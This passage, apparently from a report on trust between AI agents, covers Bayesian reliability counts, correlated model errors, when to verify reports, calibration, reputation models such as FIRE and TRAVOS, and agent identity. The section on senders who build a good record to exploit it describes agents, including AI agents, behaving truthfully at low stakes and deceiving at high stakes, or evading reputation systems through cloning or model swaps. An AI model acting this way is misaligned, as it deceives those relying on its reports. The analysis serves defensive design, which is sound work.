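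ElSalamouny and colleagues observe that forgetting is wrong for a sender whose reliability never changes, and that the research offers little guidance on choosing the forgetting factor. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, avoid setting it by hand. Their method gives a sender's earlier behaviour less weight when it has poorly predicted the sender's recent behaviour. A receiver that knows the date of a change can do better than either method. If the company replaces the unlabelled agent's model on Thursday, the coordinator should set the old counts aside that day and start again from whatever it knows about the new model.

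### Senders that make the same mistakes

The coordinator multiplied one agent's odds by the other's, which is correct only if the two err independently. Suppose three senders all say "yes", and each "yes" alone would multiply the receiver's odds by 5. If the senders err independently, together they multiply the odds by 125, and a belief of 0.40 rises to 0.99. If all three run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, their answers give no more evidence than one sender's, and the belief should rise only to 0.77.

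Language models are often closer to the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

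Models also tend to make similar errors in numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.83 between two models' errors on the same questions, or 0.6 to 0.7 after corrections for extreme values. Few of the shared errors came from mistakes in the answer key.

A receiver needs a joint record of how often two senders were right when they agreed. Their separate records don't show whether they tend to make the same mistakes, because two senders who each got nine reports out of ten correct may have missed the same question or different ones. If two reviewers have agreed thirty times and been right 26 times, the receiver should model the reliability of their agreement as Beta(27,5), which gives odds of about 5.4 to 1 that they are right, whatever their separate records suggest. Shared history is useful here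 because the contents of two matching messages don't show whether the senders reached them independently.

Shared errors also bias outcome feedback from another model. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates more accurate models. A receiver that builds its record from such judgments will give too much trust to senders that make the same mistakes as the judge.

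### When to check

A receiver that would otherwise act on a report should check it first if the chance of error times the loss the check would prevent is greater than the cost of the check. If the chance of error is 1% and the loss is $1,000, a $50 check is not worth buying because it prevents only $10 of loss on average.

The coordinator faces a 33% chance that the release will fail. Suppose a failed release would cost $10,000, holding the release until morning would cost $1,000, and opening the config would cost $50 and show whether the release would fail. Releasing now has an expected cost of $3,300, and holding costs $1,000. Opening the config first has an expected cost of $380, which is $50 plus a 33% chance of having to hold, so the coordinator should check it.

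A check is worth nothing if its result cannot change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent that can act on a stored memory, decline to act, or pay to verify the memory first. Suppose the coordinator's only available check is right 60% of the time. Even if the result favoured releasing, the chance of failure would still be 25% and the expected cost of releasing about $2,500. The coordinator would hold the release whatever the result, so it has no reason to run this check, even for free.

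Checking a sender's report also doesn't prevent the receiver's own mistakes, so even a perfect check achieves little if the receiver causes most of the errors. According to *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a stronger check in a chain of agents is worth adding if its extra cost is no more than the product of four quantities: the loss from an error, the chance that the input is already wrong, the chance that the receiver adds no error of its own, and the increase in the share of bad inputs caught.

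Language models often buy tests they don't need. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* put seven models through 324 scenarios in which the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. In one, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Claude Sonnet 5 tested before the work began in 29 of the 32 scenarios where it was best not to. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have been useless even if they were free. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every step in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

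Poor estimates of reliability do not explain all of these mistakes, because a receiver can know how far to trust a sender and still make a poor decision about what to do. When the models received the exact probabilities in 24 of the scenarios, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

The simple rule also ignores what the receiver learns from a check. A receiver that stops checking no longer updates its counts, so it will not notice if a good sender gets worse. In fifteen of the scenarios, the best first move had a slightly higher immediate expected cost but revealed something useful about the partner. In one, two advisers each proposed a shipping route. Reserving both routes had an immediate expected cost of 1.837, against 1.860 for relying on one adviser, but would show only that at least one route had worked. Relying on one adviser would show whether that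 adviser was right, and lowered the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.282 to 8.681. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best first move in all fifteen scenarios, Sonnet 5 in one and Haiku 4.5 in none.

The receiver's estimate of a sender's reliability also depends on which reports it checks. Suppose a sender makes 100 reports, 90 of them correct, and the receiver checks only those that look odd. If these are the ten wrong reports and thirty correct ones, the receiver will estimate the sender's reliability at 75% instead of 90%. Checking a few reports at random avoids this error and keeps the counts up to date.

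### Scoring how well trust matches reliability

Once a receiver has outcomes, it can test its own calibration. A reliability table groups reports by how far the receiver trusted them and compares that with the share that proved correct. Suppose the coordinator's last hundred reports came out like this:

| Trust given | Reports | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 |
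| 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 |

The coordinator trusts its favourite senders too much and its least favourite too little.

The *Brier score* reduces such a record to one number. For each report, the receiver takes the difference between the trust it gave and the outcome (1 for a correct report, 0 for a wrong one) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A receiver that trusts every report at 0.5 always scores 0.25. The coordinator scores 0.198, and would have scored 0.191 if it had set its three trust levels to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

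A receiver that gave every report a trust of 0.73, the share of all reports that were correct, would have scored 0.197, slightly better than the coordinator. It would be perfectly calibrated but would trust its best and worst senders equally. Good calibration alone therefore does not show that a receiver has learned anything about individual senders, and designers should look at the table and the score together.

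### Judging a sender without outcomes

Often the receiver never learns whether a report was correct, but it can still judge the sender by whether the report fits what it already believes. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) calls this a belief-based strategy, as opposed to an outcome-based one. For example, if someone says the Earth is flat, a listener may believe it very slightly more but will mostly think less of the speaker.

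In a simple model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and answers at random. Suppose the receiver thinks each kind is equally likely and gives a claim a probability of 0.10. When a source asserts the claim, the claim's probability rises to 0.25, and the probability that the source is reliable falls from 0.50 to 0.17. If a second, independent source then asserts the same claim, the claim's probability rises to 0.50, and the probability that the first source is reliable rises to 0.33. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in sources and found support for this model.

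Erik Olsson's model instead allows every reliability from 0 to 1, including sources that are wrong more often than right. Let p be the receiver's belief in what the sender reports and m its mean trust in the sender. The new belief is

mp / (mp + (1−m)(1−p)),

which is the odds rule again. The height of the trust curve at each reliability x is then multiplied by

(xp + (1−x)(1−p)) / (mp + (1−m)(1−p)).

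In effect, the receiver counts the report as partly correct and partly wrong, in proportion to how far it already believed the claim.

This can entrench an error. Suppose the coordinator is 90% sure that a config is correct, and a sender with a starting trust of Beta(2,1) checks it three times and reports each time that it is incorrect. The third column shows Olsson's updates after each report. The last column shows the result of computing belief and trust jointly from all the reports so far.

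| Reports of a fault | Trust in the sender | Belief that the config is in order, step by step | The same belief, from all reports jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

After the second report, trust has fallen below 0.5, so the coordinator treats the third warning as evidence that the config is fine. The joint calculation avoids this and would reach even odds after eight warnings. But it requires the receiver to keep every report and redo the calculation each time, and its result still depends heavily on the receiver's initial trust.

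Simulations show similar problems on a larger scale. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) compared ways for a receiver to estimate the quality of its evidence. With ten pieces of evidence from one source, a receiver using Olsson's rule was about as accurate as one that never changed its trust, and slightly less accurate when the source was good. Von Sydow and colleagues then simulated groups of fifty agents that gathered evidence and told their neighbours what they believed. In some runs, a group using Olsson's rule split into lasting camps with opposite beliefs, because each camp took the other's reports as evidence for its own view. The agents had no motive to split, and the updating rule alone caused it.

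The strategy does have advantages. In the same simulations, groups that updated their trust approached the truth faster at first than groups with fixed trust, although the fixed-trust groups overtook them later when the evidence was weak. *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, a model description in the Computational Model Library, adds that the strategy can beat a fixed guess when the receiver's background knowledge is accurate enough. For example, an expert has good reason to trust a newcomer less after hearing them get the basics wrong. People also seem to judge sources this way; von Sydow and colleagues cite *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) as evidence.

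Von Sydow and colleagues also question how sharply the two strategies differ, because a receiver must interpret outcomes too, and the objection about borrowed beliefs applies to those interpretations. The practical difference is still large, because a release that crashes is much harder to explain away than a report that sounds wrong. A receiver that has to judge some reports by fit can limit the damage by storing those judgments separately from its checked counts, so that it can correct them if an outcome arrives later.

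## Senders who build a good record in order to exploit it

The counting model treats a sender's reports like tosses of a weighted coin. The weighting may change over time, which is why forgetting helps, but it doesn't depend on how much the receiver has bet on the next toss. A sender with its own goals can tell the truth when the stakes are low and lie when they are high. Suppose the unlabelled agent's eighteen correct reports all concerned small changes to a help page. If the agent, or whoever runs it, would gain from a bad decision about the payment service, those reports are weak evidence about whether tonight's warning is true.

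### How interests limit what a message can tell

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a single exchange in which a sender knows something the receiver doesn't, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. In every *equilibrium* (a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own), the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, explains that the ranges can be narrower, and so give the receiver more information, when the two sides' interests are closer. When their interests are opposed, the receiver learns nothing from the message, because the receiver would use any information to the sender's disadvantage, and the sender would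 do better to send a message unrelated to the facts.

### A friend or an enemy

A receiver often doesn't know whether a sender is a friend, who shares its interests and tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed to its own. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows that even an enemy has a reason to be accurate for a time, because a receiver that has found its reports true will rely on later ones. Sobel concludes that senders become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, which can sustain long relationships without binding contracts. He also identifies situations in which a sender benefits from exploiting the trust it has built.

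An example shows when that happens. Suppose the coordinator must twice choose between two configs. Each time, either config is equally likely to be the right one, and the coordinator can't check beforehand. A wrong choice costs $100 the first time and $1,000 the second. The sender knows which one is right, and the coordinator finds out after each choice. The coordinator thinks there is an 80% chance that the sender is a friend. An enemy gains whatever the coordinator loses.

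| Enemy's plan | Gain from first choice | Expected gain from second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie at once | $100 | $500 | $600 |
| Tell the truth, then lie | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An enemy that lies in its first report exposes itself, and the coordinator then has to guess the second time, losing $500 on average. The enemy does better by waiting until the second report to lie, so the first report will be true whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. The coordinator should therefore trust the sender exactly as much after the first report as before it. It should still follow the second report, because its expected loss from doing so is $200, compared with $500 from guessing.

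Now suppose the second choice puts only $150 at stake. The enemy gets $175 by lying at once and $150 by waiting, so it lies at once. A correct first report, which was worthless as evidence in the first case, therefore proves that the sender is a friend. The enemy's best choice changes when the second stake is twice the first.

A low-stakes record can also fall between these extremes. If the stakes were the original ones but the coordinator started with 30% trust, an enemy that always told the truth in its first report would still be too distrusted to profit later. In equilibrium, the enemy lies in its first report four times in seven, so a true first report raises the coordinator's trust to 50%.

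The example assumes that friends never make mistakes. If a friend is instead wrong 10% of the time and an enemy is certain to lie about the large decision, a false report about that decision lowers the coordinator's trust from 80% to 29%. In the counting model, one more wrong report would lower the estimate of the unlabelled agent's reliability only from 0.86 to 0.83, because the model counts a possible betrayal as an ordinary error.

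Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested a game of this kind on people. Each pair played twenty rounds, and the fifth counted five times as much as any other. In the main version, one sender in five was a program that always told the truth, and the rest were people who earned more when the receiver did badly. Receivers knew that human senders lied about half the time. About 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice the share that equilibrium theory predicted. These senders averaged 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner.

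Of the receivers who had received four true messages, 57% relied on the sender more in the fifth round, and only 24% became more cautious. Their trust would make sense if human senders lied at random. Four true messages would then make it 80% likely that the sender was the program, and the chance of a lie in the fifth round would be only 10%. In fact, a receiver was more likely to have met a person who would lie in the fifth round than to have met the program. In another version, the researchers told receivers how the senders were paid. Waiting to lie still gave senders an advantage in the first two games, but no significant advantage in the last three. Knowing a sender's motives seems to protect receivers, but only after some practice.

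### Defences and what they cost

One defence is to weight past reports by what the sender could have gained by lying. If only two of the unlabelled agent's twenty reports concerned anything as important as the payment service, and both were correct, the coordinator should start from those two, which would lower its estimate from 0.86 to 0.75. This leaves a much shorter record, which the coordinator can lengthen only by relying on the agent when a lie would do harm. Even those two reports are weaker evidence if the agent expects to gain more by lying later.

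The coordinator can also limit how fast the stakes rise. In the example with two configs, if each stake is less than double the one before, an enemy does best to lie in its first report, however long the series is. A coordinator that starts at $100 and raises the stake by 90% each time would have to go through eight smaller decisions before relying on the sender for a $10,000 one. This result depends on the coordinator having to guess once it has exposed the sender. If the coordinator could stop dealing with the sender and lose nothing more, an enemy would have more to lose from exposure and would do better to wait for any rise in the stakes, however small. A fixed cap, set at what the coordinator can afford to lose, works whatever the sender's motives, but the coordinator then has to make its largest decisions without that sender.

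Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, show how much a gradual start can delay the benefits of working together. In their model, the receiver rather than the sender may have a hidden bias, and the sender reveals the truth only as long as the receiver has acted fairly. The stakes change by the same factor each round, 4b², where b is the size of the possible bias on a scale that puts the two possible facts one unit apart. This factor leaves a biased receiver indifferent between exploiting the sender now and waiting. With b = 1, the stakes quadruple each round, so the first of five rounds carries 0.3% of the total and the last carries 75%. With b below 1/2, the stakes shrink from round to round, so starting small isn't always best.

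Continued checking is another defence, but a low rate of random checks does little to stop a sender that is waiting for a large decision. Suppose the coordinator can check a report before acting on it, and will check everything from a sender it has caught lying. An enemy that lies about the $100 decision gains $100 if the report goes unchecked, and nothing afterwards. It gains more by waiting for the $1,000 decision, unless the coordinator checks at least 90% of reports at that level. The coordinator should therefore concentrate its checks on large decisions. Random checks are more useful for reports whose outcomes the coordinator would otherwise never learn, because a sender that can't predict the checks has to be accurate throughout, but they take the same resources even when the sender is honest.

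Requiring a deposit means that a sender loses money if it cheats. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that earns fees on the business clients entrust to it, but can at any time take part of the value and start again from a worse position. The agent attracts more business when its ratings are better and when more evidence supports them. A strong record therefore gives it more to lose by cheating, but also more to take. The paper analyses a deposit proportional to the business the agent handles.

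The deposit may have to be large. Suppose an agent can take half the money it handles, earns a 5% fee for honest work, and can start again for free. Tying up money in a deposit costs it 4% of the deposit. Leaving aside future business and the cost of doing the work, cheating pays better than honesty until the deposit reaches about 47% of the money handled. An honest agent would give up more than a third of its fee to provide that deposit. The value of future business lowers the deposit needed, but by less if an agent can rebuild a good record quickly.

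### Shedding a bad record

All these defences weaken if a sender caught lying can come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for people on the internet. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs, and newcomers replace those who leave each period. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

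If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous period, and the threat of losing that cooperation keeps nearly everyone honest. If new names are free, a player can cheat, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. To prevent this, newcomers have to "pay their dues" by cooperating while established players sometimes cheat them. Friedman and Resnick mention that when people traded cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would reciprocate.

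These dues fall on honest newcomers too, since nobody can tell them from returning cheats. When 10% of the population turns over each period, the dues reduce the total payoff by about 5% of what full cooperation would yield. Distrusting newcomers only after someone has misbehaved would rarely spare them in a large population, because somebody makes a mistake almost every period. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with a small rate of mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than dues. Starting newcomers at low stakes does worse, because dues transfer value from newcomers to established players, whereas low stakes keep that value from being created.

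This result affects how far a receiver should trust strangers by default. A receiver that follows Reid's principle of credulity gives every stranger some trust, which gives exposed senders a reason to return under new names. Even if nearly all strangers are honest now, trusting them readily may attract dishonest ones. The right level of starting trust therefore depends partly on how easily a sender can get a new name.

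A sender that takes a new name also loses the good part of its record. Gatta and colleagues note that an agent that cheats and keeps its name may get a bad rating but retain the weight of a long history. Losing the name is the harsher punishment in their model, because both the rating and the history start again. A receiver can impose much the same penalty. If the coordinator established that the unlabelled agent had lied deliberately, it should discard the eighteen earlier successes instead of averaging the lie in with them.

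An entry fee for each new name would also discourage cheats without mistreating newcomers. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest participants who are poor. Friedman and Resnick note that fees have an advantage over forfeitable deposits because nobody has to rule on who misbehaved.

Their preferred solution is for an intermediary to check who is applying and certify only one name per person for each community. A cryptographic method keeps the intermediary from learning which name it has certified, so people can stay anonymous but cannot shed their records. The scheme requires the intermediary to tell one applicant from another.

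### What the record belongs to

With AI agents, it is often unclear what counts as one applicant. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Claude agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends out small open-source agents to survey nearby networks. Months later, investigators find that somebody's agent used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small agents no longer exist, and none of the remaining systems accepts responsibility.

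A track record could belong to any of several parts of a single agent. *AI Identity* (2026) separates the model, the configured agent (its system prompt, persona and permitted tools) and the running process, and notes that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. *ARMS* (2025), a proposal for rating contributors to open-source software, distinguishes the model family, the deployed version, the surrounding software and the human or organisation operating it. A system that keeps one record for all of these may blame a trustworthy operator for another company's risky software, or treat several versions of a fast-changing agent as one stable contributor.

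Whose record the receiver should keep depends on what it wants to predict. A record used to predict competence should mostly be tied to the deployed version, including its prompt and tools, since these determine which mistakes the agent makes. Twenty checked reports from one copy are good evidence about another copy with the same configuration and kind of work. A record used to predict honesty should be tied to whoever decides what the agent is trying to achieve. If an operator tells an agent to be accurate for a month and then to mislead, the model may not be at fault, and a record tied to the model would let the operator start afresh by switching models. *ARMS* therefore keeps the operator's reputation separate from the agent's.

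Arbel and colleagues expect agents to pursue goals that no human chose, so an operator isn't always the right target. They distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which tells agents apart by their goals. They argue for thick identification using the example of twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, and Anna always gets the blame when Betty misbehaves, Betty has no reason to stop. If each twin is content as long as either succeeds, Anna will accept the punishment while Betty carries on, and only punishing both will deter them.

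The same reasoning applies to copies of a model. If copies share a goal, one can ruin its own record to benefit the others, so a receiver that catches one should lower its trust in all of them. If they have different goals, lowering trust in all of them punishes copies that did nothing wrong and leaves the guilty one with less to fear. It is hard to tell from outside whether copies share a goal. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs, with a digital certificate for every official action. The AIs in charge would risk losing the entity's money and computing power if they shared control with agents that had other goals, so over time the entity should act as one agent. The record would then belong to the entity. However, the proposal depends on legislation and on the AIs being competent enough to protect the entity's resources.

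The opposite problem arises when the model behind a name changes, because the receiver still sees the same agent when it may be dealing with a different one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) warns that bad actors could use cloned or model-swapped agents to get around reputation systems, and proposes tying an agent's identity cryptographically to the model actually running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers signal material changes, such as fine-tuning, and that the agent's credentials then be checked again. With either measure, the coordinator would know when to stop relying on its old counts, but not how many of them still apply.

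That requires comparing the two models. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes a way to measure how far an agent's behaviour drifts when its model is replaced but its stored state and instructions stay the same. The method uses the agent's account of itself, another model's judgment of its outputs, and a comparison of its decisions with known correct answers. The last is the most useful to a receiver. The coordinator could give the new model the twenty questions its predecessor answered, without the answers in its memory, and see whether it gets the same eighteen right. This would test competence but reveal little about motives, since a sender waiting to exploit its record on a large decision would also do well on old questions.

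An agent's memory can also change while its model stays the same. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) treats an agent's commitments, its editable memory and its procedures as separate parts, with a replaceable model doing the reasoning. If an engineer clears the unlabelled agent's memory, its record on files it reads afresh each time should still be a reliable guide, but its record on questions it answered from months of notes should not. Arbel and colleagues count accumulated memories among the things that shape an agent's goals, so editing the memory may do more harm than clearing it. If the coordinator learns that someone has rewritten the unlabelled agent's notes, it should question the agent's honesty as well as its competence, even though the agent's name and model are unchanged.

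## Simulations of trust among software agents

The calculations so far concern one receiver dealing with a few senders. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have also simulated markets in which hundreds of trading agents choose partners and tell each other how their dealings went. An agent in such a market usually has to predict how well a partner will do a job, rather than whether a report is true. But it also receives reports from *witnesses*, third parties who describe their own dealings with a partner, and has to decide how much to believe them, as a receiver does with a sender.

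Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis was the first attempt to model trust for software agents. In *Reputation assessment*, a survey of such models, Taylor, Barakat and colleagues (2018) note that Marsh distinguished general trust from trust in a particular partner in a particular situation. An agent that makes this distinction could trust a reviewer in general but not on load tests.

Jøsang and Ismail's beta reputation system collects users' ratings of one another centrally and scores each user by the counting method already described. SPORAS, which Zacharia and Maes proposed in 2000, is also centralized and adjusts a user's single score after each new rating. In both systems, every receiver sees the same score for a partner, so the receiver's own experience with that partner has no special weight.

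### FIRE and its four sources

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, proposed a model in which each agent makes its own judgment from four sources:

- The agent's own dealings with the partner, of which it keeps the latest ratings.
- Roles. The agent's owner writes rules, for instance that a buyer should expect slightly less than the agreed quality from an ordinary seller.
- Witnesses. The agent asks its acquaintances about the partner, and those who know nothing refer it to acquaintances of their own.
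- References. The partner collects signed ratings from its past clients and shows the ones it chooses, as a job applicant would.

Huynh (2006), in *Trust and Reputation in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, gives a fuller version of the arithmetic. Every rating is a number v between −1 and +1. The trust that comes from one source is the weighted average of its ratings,

T = Σωv / Σω.

The weight ω of a rating halves every five rounds of the simulation, so recent dealings count most. For a role, ω is the strength that the owner gave the rule. Each source also has a reliability,

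ρ = (1 − 0.5^Σω) × (1 − d/2),

where d is the average distance of the ratings from T. The first factor grows with the amount of evidence: one fresh rating gives 0.5, two give 0.75 and three give 0.875. The second factor falls when the ratings disagree. The agent then averages the four values of T, weighting each by ρ times a number W for the source's importance. Huynh set W at 1 for own dealings and for roles, 0.5 for witnesses and 0.25 for references, which probably flatter the partner.

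This formula can give a reviewer's title too much weight when reports are scored only as right or wrong. Suppose the coordinator scores each correct report as +1 and each wrong one as −1, and its owner has written a rule that assigns senior reviewers a trust of +0.6, with a strength of 0.8. A senior reviewer makes one report per round and gets six of its last ten right, with the errors evenly spread, so its record gives a T of about 0.2. But +1 and −1 are so far apart that the record's reliability is only about 0.51, compared with 0.43 for the rule. The title therefore gets 45% of the weight. Overall trust is 0.38, as if the reviewer were right 69% of the time instead of 60%.

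A longer record would hardly change this, because the first factor is already close to 1. But in the counting model, a title's share of the weight shrinks with every checked report. Huynh and colleagues designed FIRE for graded quality, where a wide spread is a good reason for doubt. Anyone who reuses it for true and false reports should change how the formula treats spread.

### The simulated market

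Huynh tested FIRE in a market of 100 providers, all offering the same service, and groups of 500 consumers. Ten providers were good, 40 ordinary and 45 bad, with each one's performance varying randomly around its own average. The other five were unpredictable. A consumer gained or lost up to 10 points in each interaction. The simulation placed all agents on a sphere, and a provider's service got worse for consumers outside its normal range. Consumers often tried unknown providers at first, but increasingly chose the one they trusted most.

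One group of consumers chose at random and averaged about −1 point per interaction. A second group used SPORAS and a third used FIRE. In a separate run, Huynh compared consumers who used references with those who didn't. The table shows the average points from the first, fifth and tenth interactions.

| Consumers' sources | 1st | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPORAS | 0.20 | 3.53 | 3.62 |
| FIRE | −0.16 | 5.06 | 5.53 |
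| Separate run: own dealings and witnesses | −0.50 | 0.40 | 2.57 |
| Separate run: own dealings, witnesses and references | 0.71 | 5.02 | 5.89 |

FIRE outperformed SPORAS from the second interaction on, even though after ten rounds a FIRE judgment drew on an average of 3.3 ratings and a SPORAS score on 15.6. Huynh attributes this to SPORAS mixing in ratings from consumers in other places, who get a different quality of service from the same provider. A consumer's own interactions with a provider show what service that consumer will get. The size of FIRE's advantage therefore depends on how much a provider's service varies between consumers, and pooled ratings would be more useful in a market where each provider gave everyone the same service.

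FIRE also did best in markets made up entirely of good, ordinary or bad providers. When every provider was unpredictable, none of the three groups did better than the others, because providers' past performance did not predict their future performance.

Much of FIRE's early success came from references, even though a provider shows only its best ones. Selected references can still be useful if the referees are honest, because a bad provider has few good ratings to show. Providers in this market collected references quickly because hundreds of consumers were rating only 100 providers. An agent that has worked for two clients would have far fewer references to show.

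### When agents join, leave or change

Huynh then tested several changes that made the market less stable, one at a time. Replacing up to 5% of the consumers each round had little effect on SPORAS's performance, because newcomers could use its store of ratings immediately. FIRE did slightly worse than before because its consumers depend on one another as witnesses, but it still performed better than SPORAS.

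SPORAS performed worse when the providers changed. Huynh replaced up to 2% of the providers each round, or gave each provider a 10% chance per round of getting up to one point better or worse. FIRE's consumers still averaged around 6 points. When providers could switch type, for example from good to bad, FIRE's average fell to around 4 points and SPORAS's fell much further. With every kind of change at once, FIRE's consumers averaged between 4 and 5, while SPORAS did little better than choosing at random. Huynh attributes FIRE's stability to its recency weighting, which is a form of forgetting.

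### How soon own experience is enough

Consumers that relied only on their own dealings did worst of the informed groups. In Huynh's market they needed more than 100 dealings to reach a reasonable level, and even then they did worse than consumers that used references had done after five. Consumers that also asked witnesses stayed ahead of them for all 200 dealings Huynh reports. This counts against the strong form of the thesis, because a consumer that trusted only partners it already knew would have missed these gains.

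In the 2004 experiments, by contrast, it took only about 50 dealings for consumers who relied on their own experience to catch up with those who also asked witnesses. Adding references helped for the first 44 dealings. After that, consumers who used them fell slightly behind at times, because the references overstated quality. That market had only ten bad providers, along with ten good, 55 ordinary and 25 unpredictable ones. With fewer bad providers, trial and error leads to fewer bad dealings, which probably explains at least part of the difference. Both experiments count dealings with all providers together, so they don't show how long a record with one sender has to be.

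### Asking witnesses only when in doubt

FIRE combines whatever sources it has, but Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) designed *TRAVOS* so that the receiver consults its own record first. The receiver estimates the partner's reliability with the counting model and then calculates its *confidence*, the probability that the true reliability lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. It asks witnesses only if its confidence is below a threshold.

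*Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources* (Teacy, 2006) gives an example with a margin of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.95. At these settings, a receiver needs no witnesses after eight dealings if all of them went well, or after about 20 if half did. The coordinator's record of the unlabelled agent, with 18 correct reports out of 20, gives a confidence of about 0.99, so the coordinator would not consult any witnesses.

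In Teacy's example, an agent has to choose one of three suppliers of web content. Its own record is as follows:

| Supplier | Good dealings | Bad dealings | Estimate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 14 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| C | 18 | 11 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

B looks best, but the agent has dealt with B only three times, so it asks three witnesses. The first, a competitor of B, lies and reports 15 good dealings and 46 bad ones. The second reports four good and one bad, and the third reports three good and none bad. Together, these reports give B an estimate of 0.32, and the agent would choose C.

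The agent can detect this from its own record of the witness. It looks up earlier cases in which it dealt with a partner after this witness gave a similarly poor report. A report counts as similar if it implied a success rate between 0.2 and 0.4. Of 15 such dealings, 11 went well. Given those results, the probability that the true success rate after such reports lies between 0.2 and 0.4 is only 0.0049, and the agent uses this probability as the weight of the witness's report. The other two witnesses get weights of 0.78 and 0.74.

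TRAVOS uses these weights to pull each report towards Beta(1,1), which represents no evidence. The liar's 61 dealings then count as 0.02 of a dealing, while the five from an honest witness count as 3.3. The estimate for B rises to 0.74, and the agent chooses B. These estimates leave out the agent's own three dealings with B. Including them would give 0.35 before the discount and 0.82 after it, so the agent would make the same choices.

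The discount also protects the receiver against witnesses who invent long records. Suppose earlier evidence about a partner gives a Beta(540,280) distribution, with a mean of 0.66. Counted in full, a report of 200 good and 200 bad dealings would lower the mean to 0.61, and a report of 5,000 of each would lower it to 0.51. TRAVOS shrinks very large counts the most unless the witness has proved almost perfectly accurate.

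### When witnesses lie

Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta reputation system that discards reports far from the average. The receiver had to estimate the reliability of 101 providers, whose true values were spread evenly from 0 to 1. It had never dealt with them, so it relied on reports from 20 witnesses. Accurate witnesses reported their true counts, noisy ones added random errors, and liars subtracted their estimates from 1, so that 0.9 became 0.1. Guessing 0.5 for every provider would give an average error of 0.25.

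When half the witnesses were liars, both systems beat that guess. TRAVOS became more accurate as the receiver gained experience of each witness, while the beta system did not improve, because it doesn't track which witnesses were misleading before. When all the witnesses were liars, both systems did worse than guessing, though TRAVOS was less affected. The beta system was slightly better than TRAVOS only when every witness was noisy and the receiver had fewer than ten past dealings with each. Teacy and colleagues attribute this to the random errors averaging out.

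In another experiment, the receiver also had up to 20 dealings of its own with each provider. Under the counting model, the root-mean-square error of its estimates from these dealings alone should fall from 0.29 with no dealings to 0.15 after five and 0.09 after 20. Witnesses were therefore most useful at the start. But when half the witnesses were liars and the receiver had only ten past dealings with each witness, using their reports made its estimates worse for a time than using its own record alone. This did not happen with 20 past dealings per witness. A receiver therefore needs some history with its witnesses before it can safely rely on them when it lacks history with a provider.

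FIRE's defence against liars is similar. After dealing with a provider, the consumer compares its own rating with each witness's. If the two differ by 0.5 or more, it gives the witness the lowest possible score, and it ignores witnesses whose average score is zero or less. When every witness exaggerated providers' quality, FIRE's consumers were misled at first, then ignored them and relied on their own experience. When fewer than half of the witnesses or referees lied, consumers did about as well as when all of them were honest. Small lies were harder to detect than large ones. Lies that lowered every provider's rating did little damage even to SPORAS, because the good providers still ranked highest.

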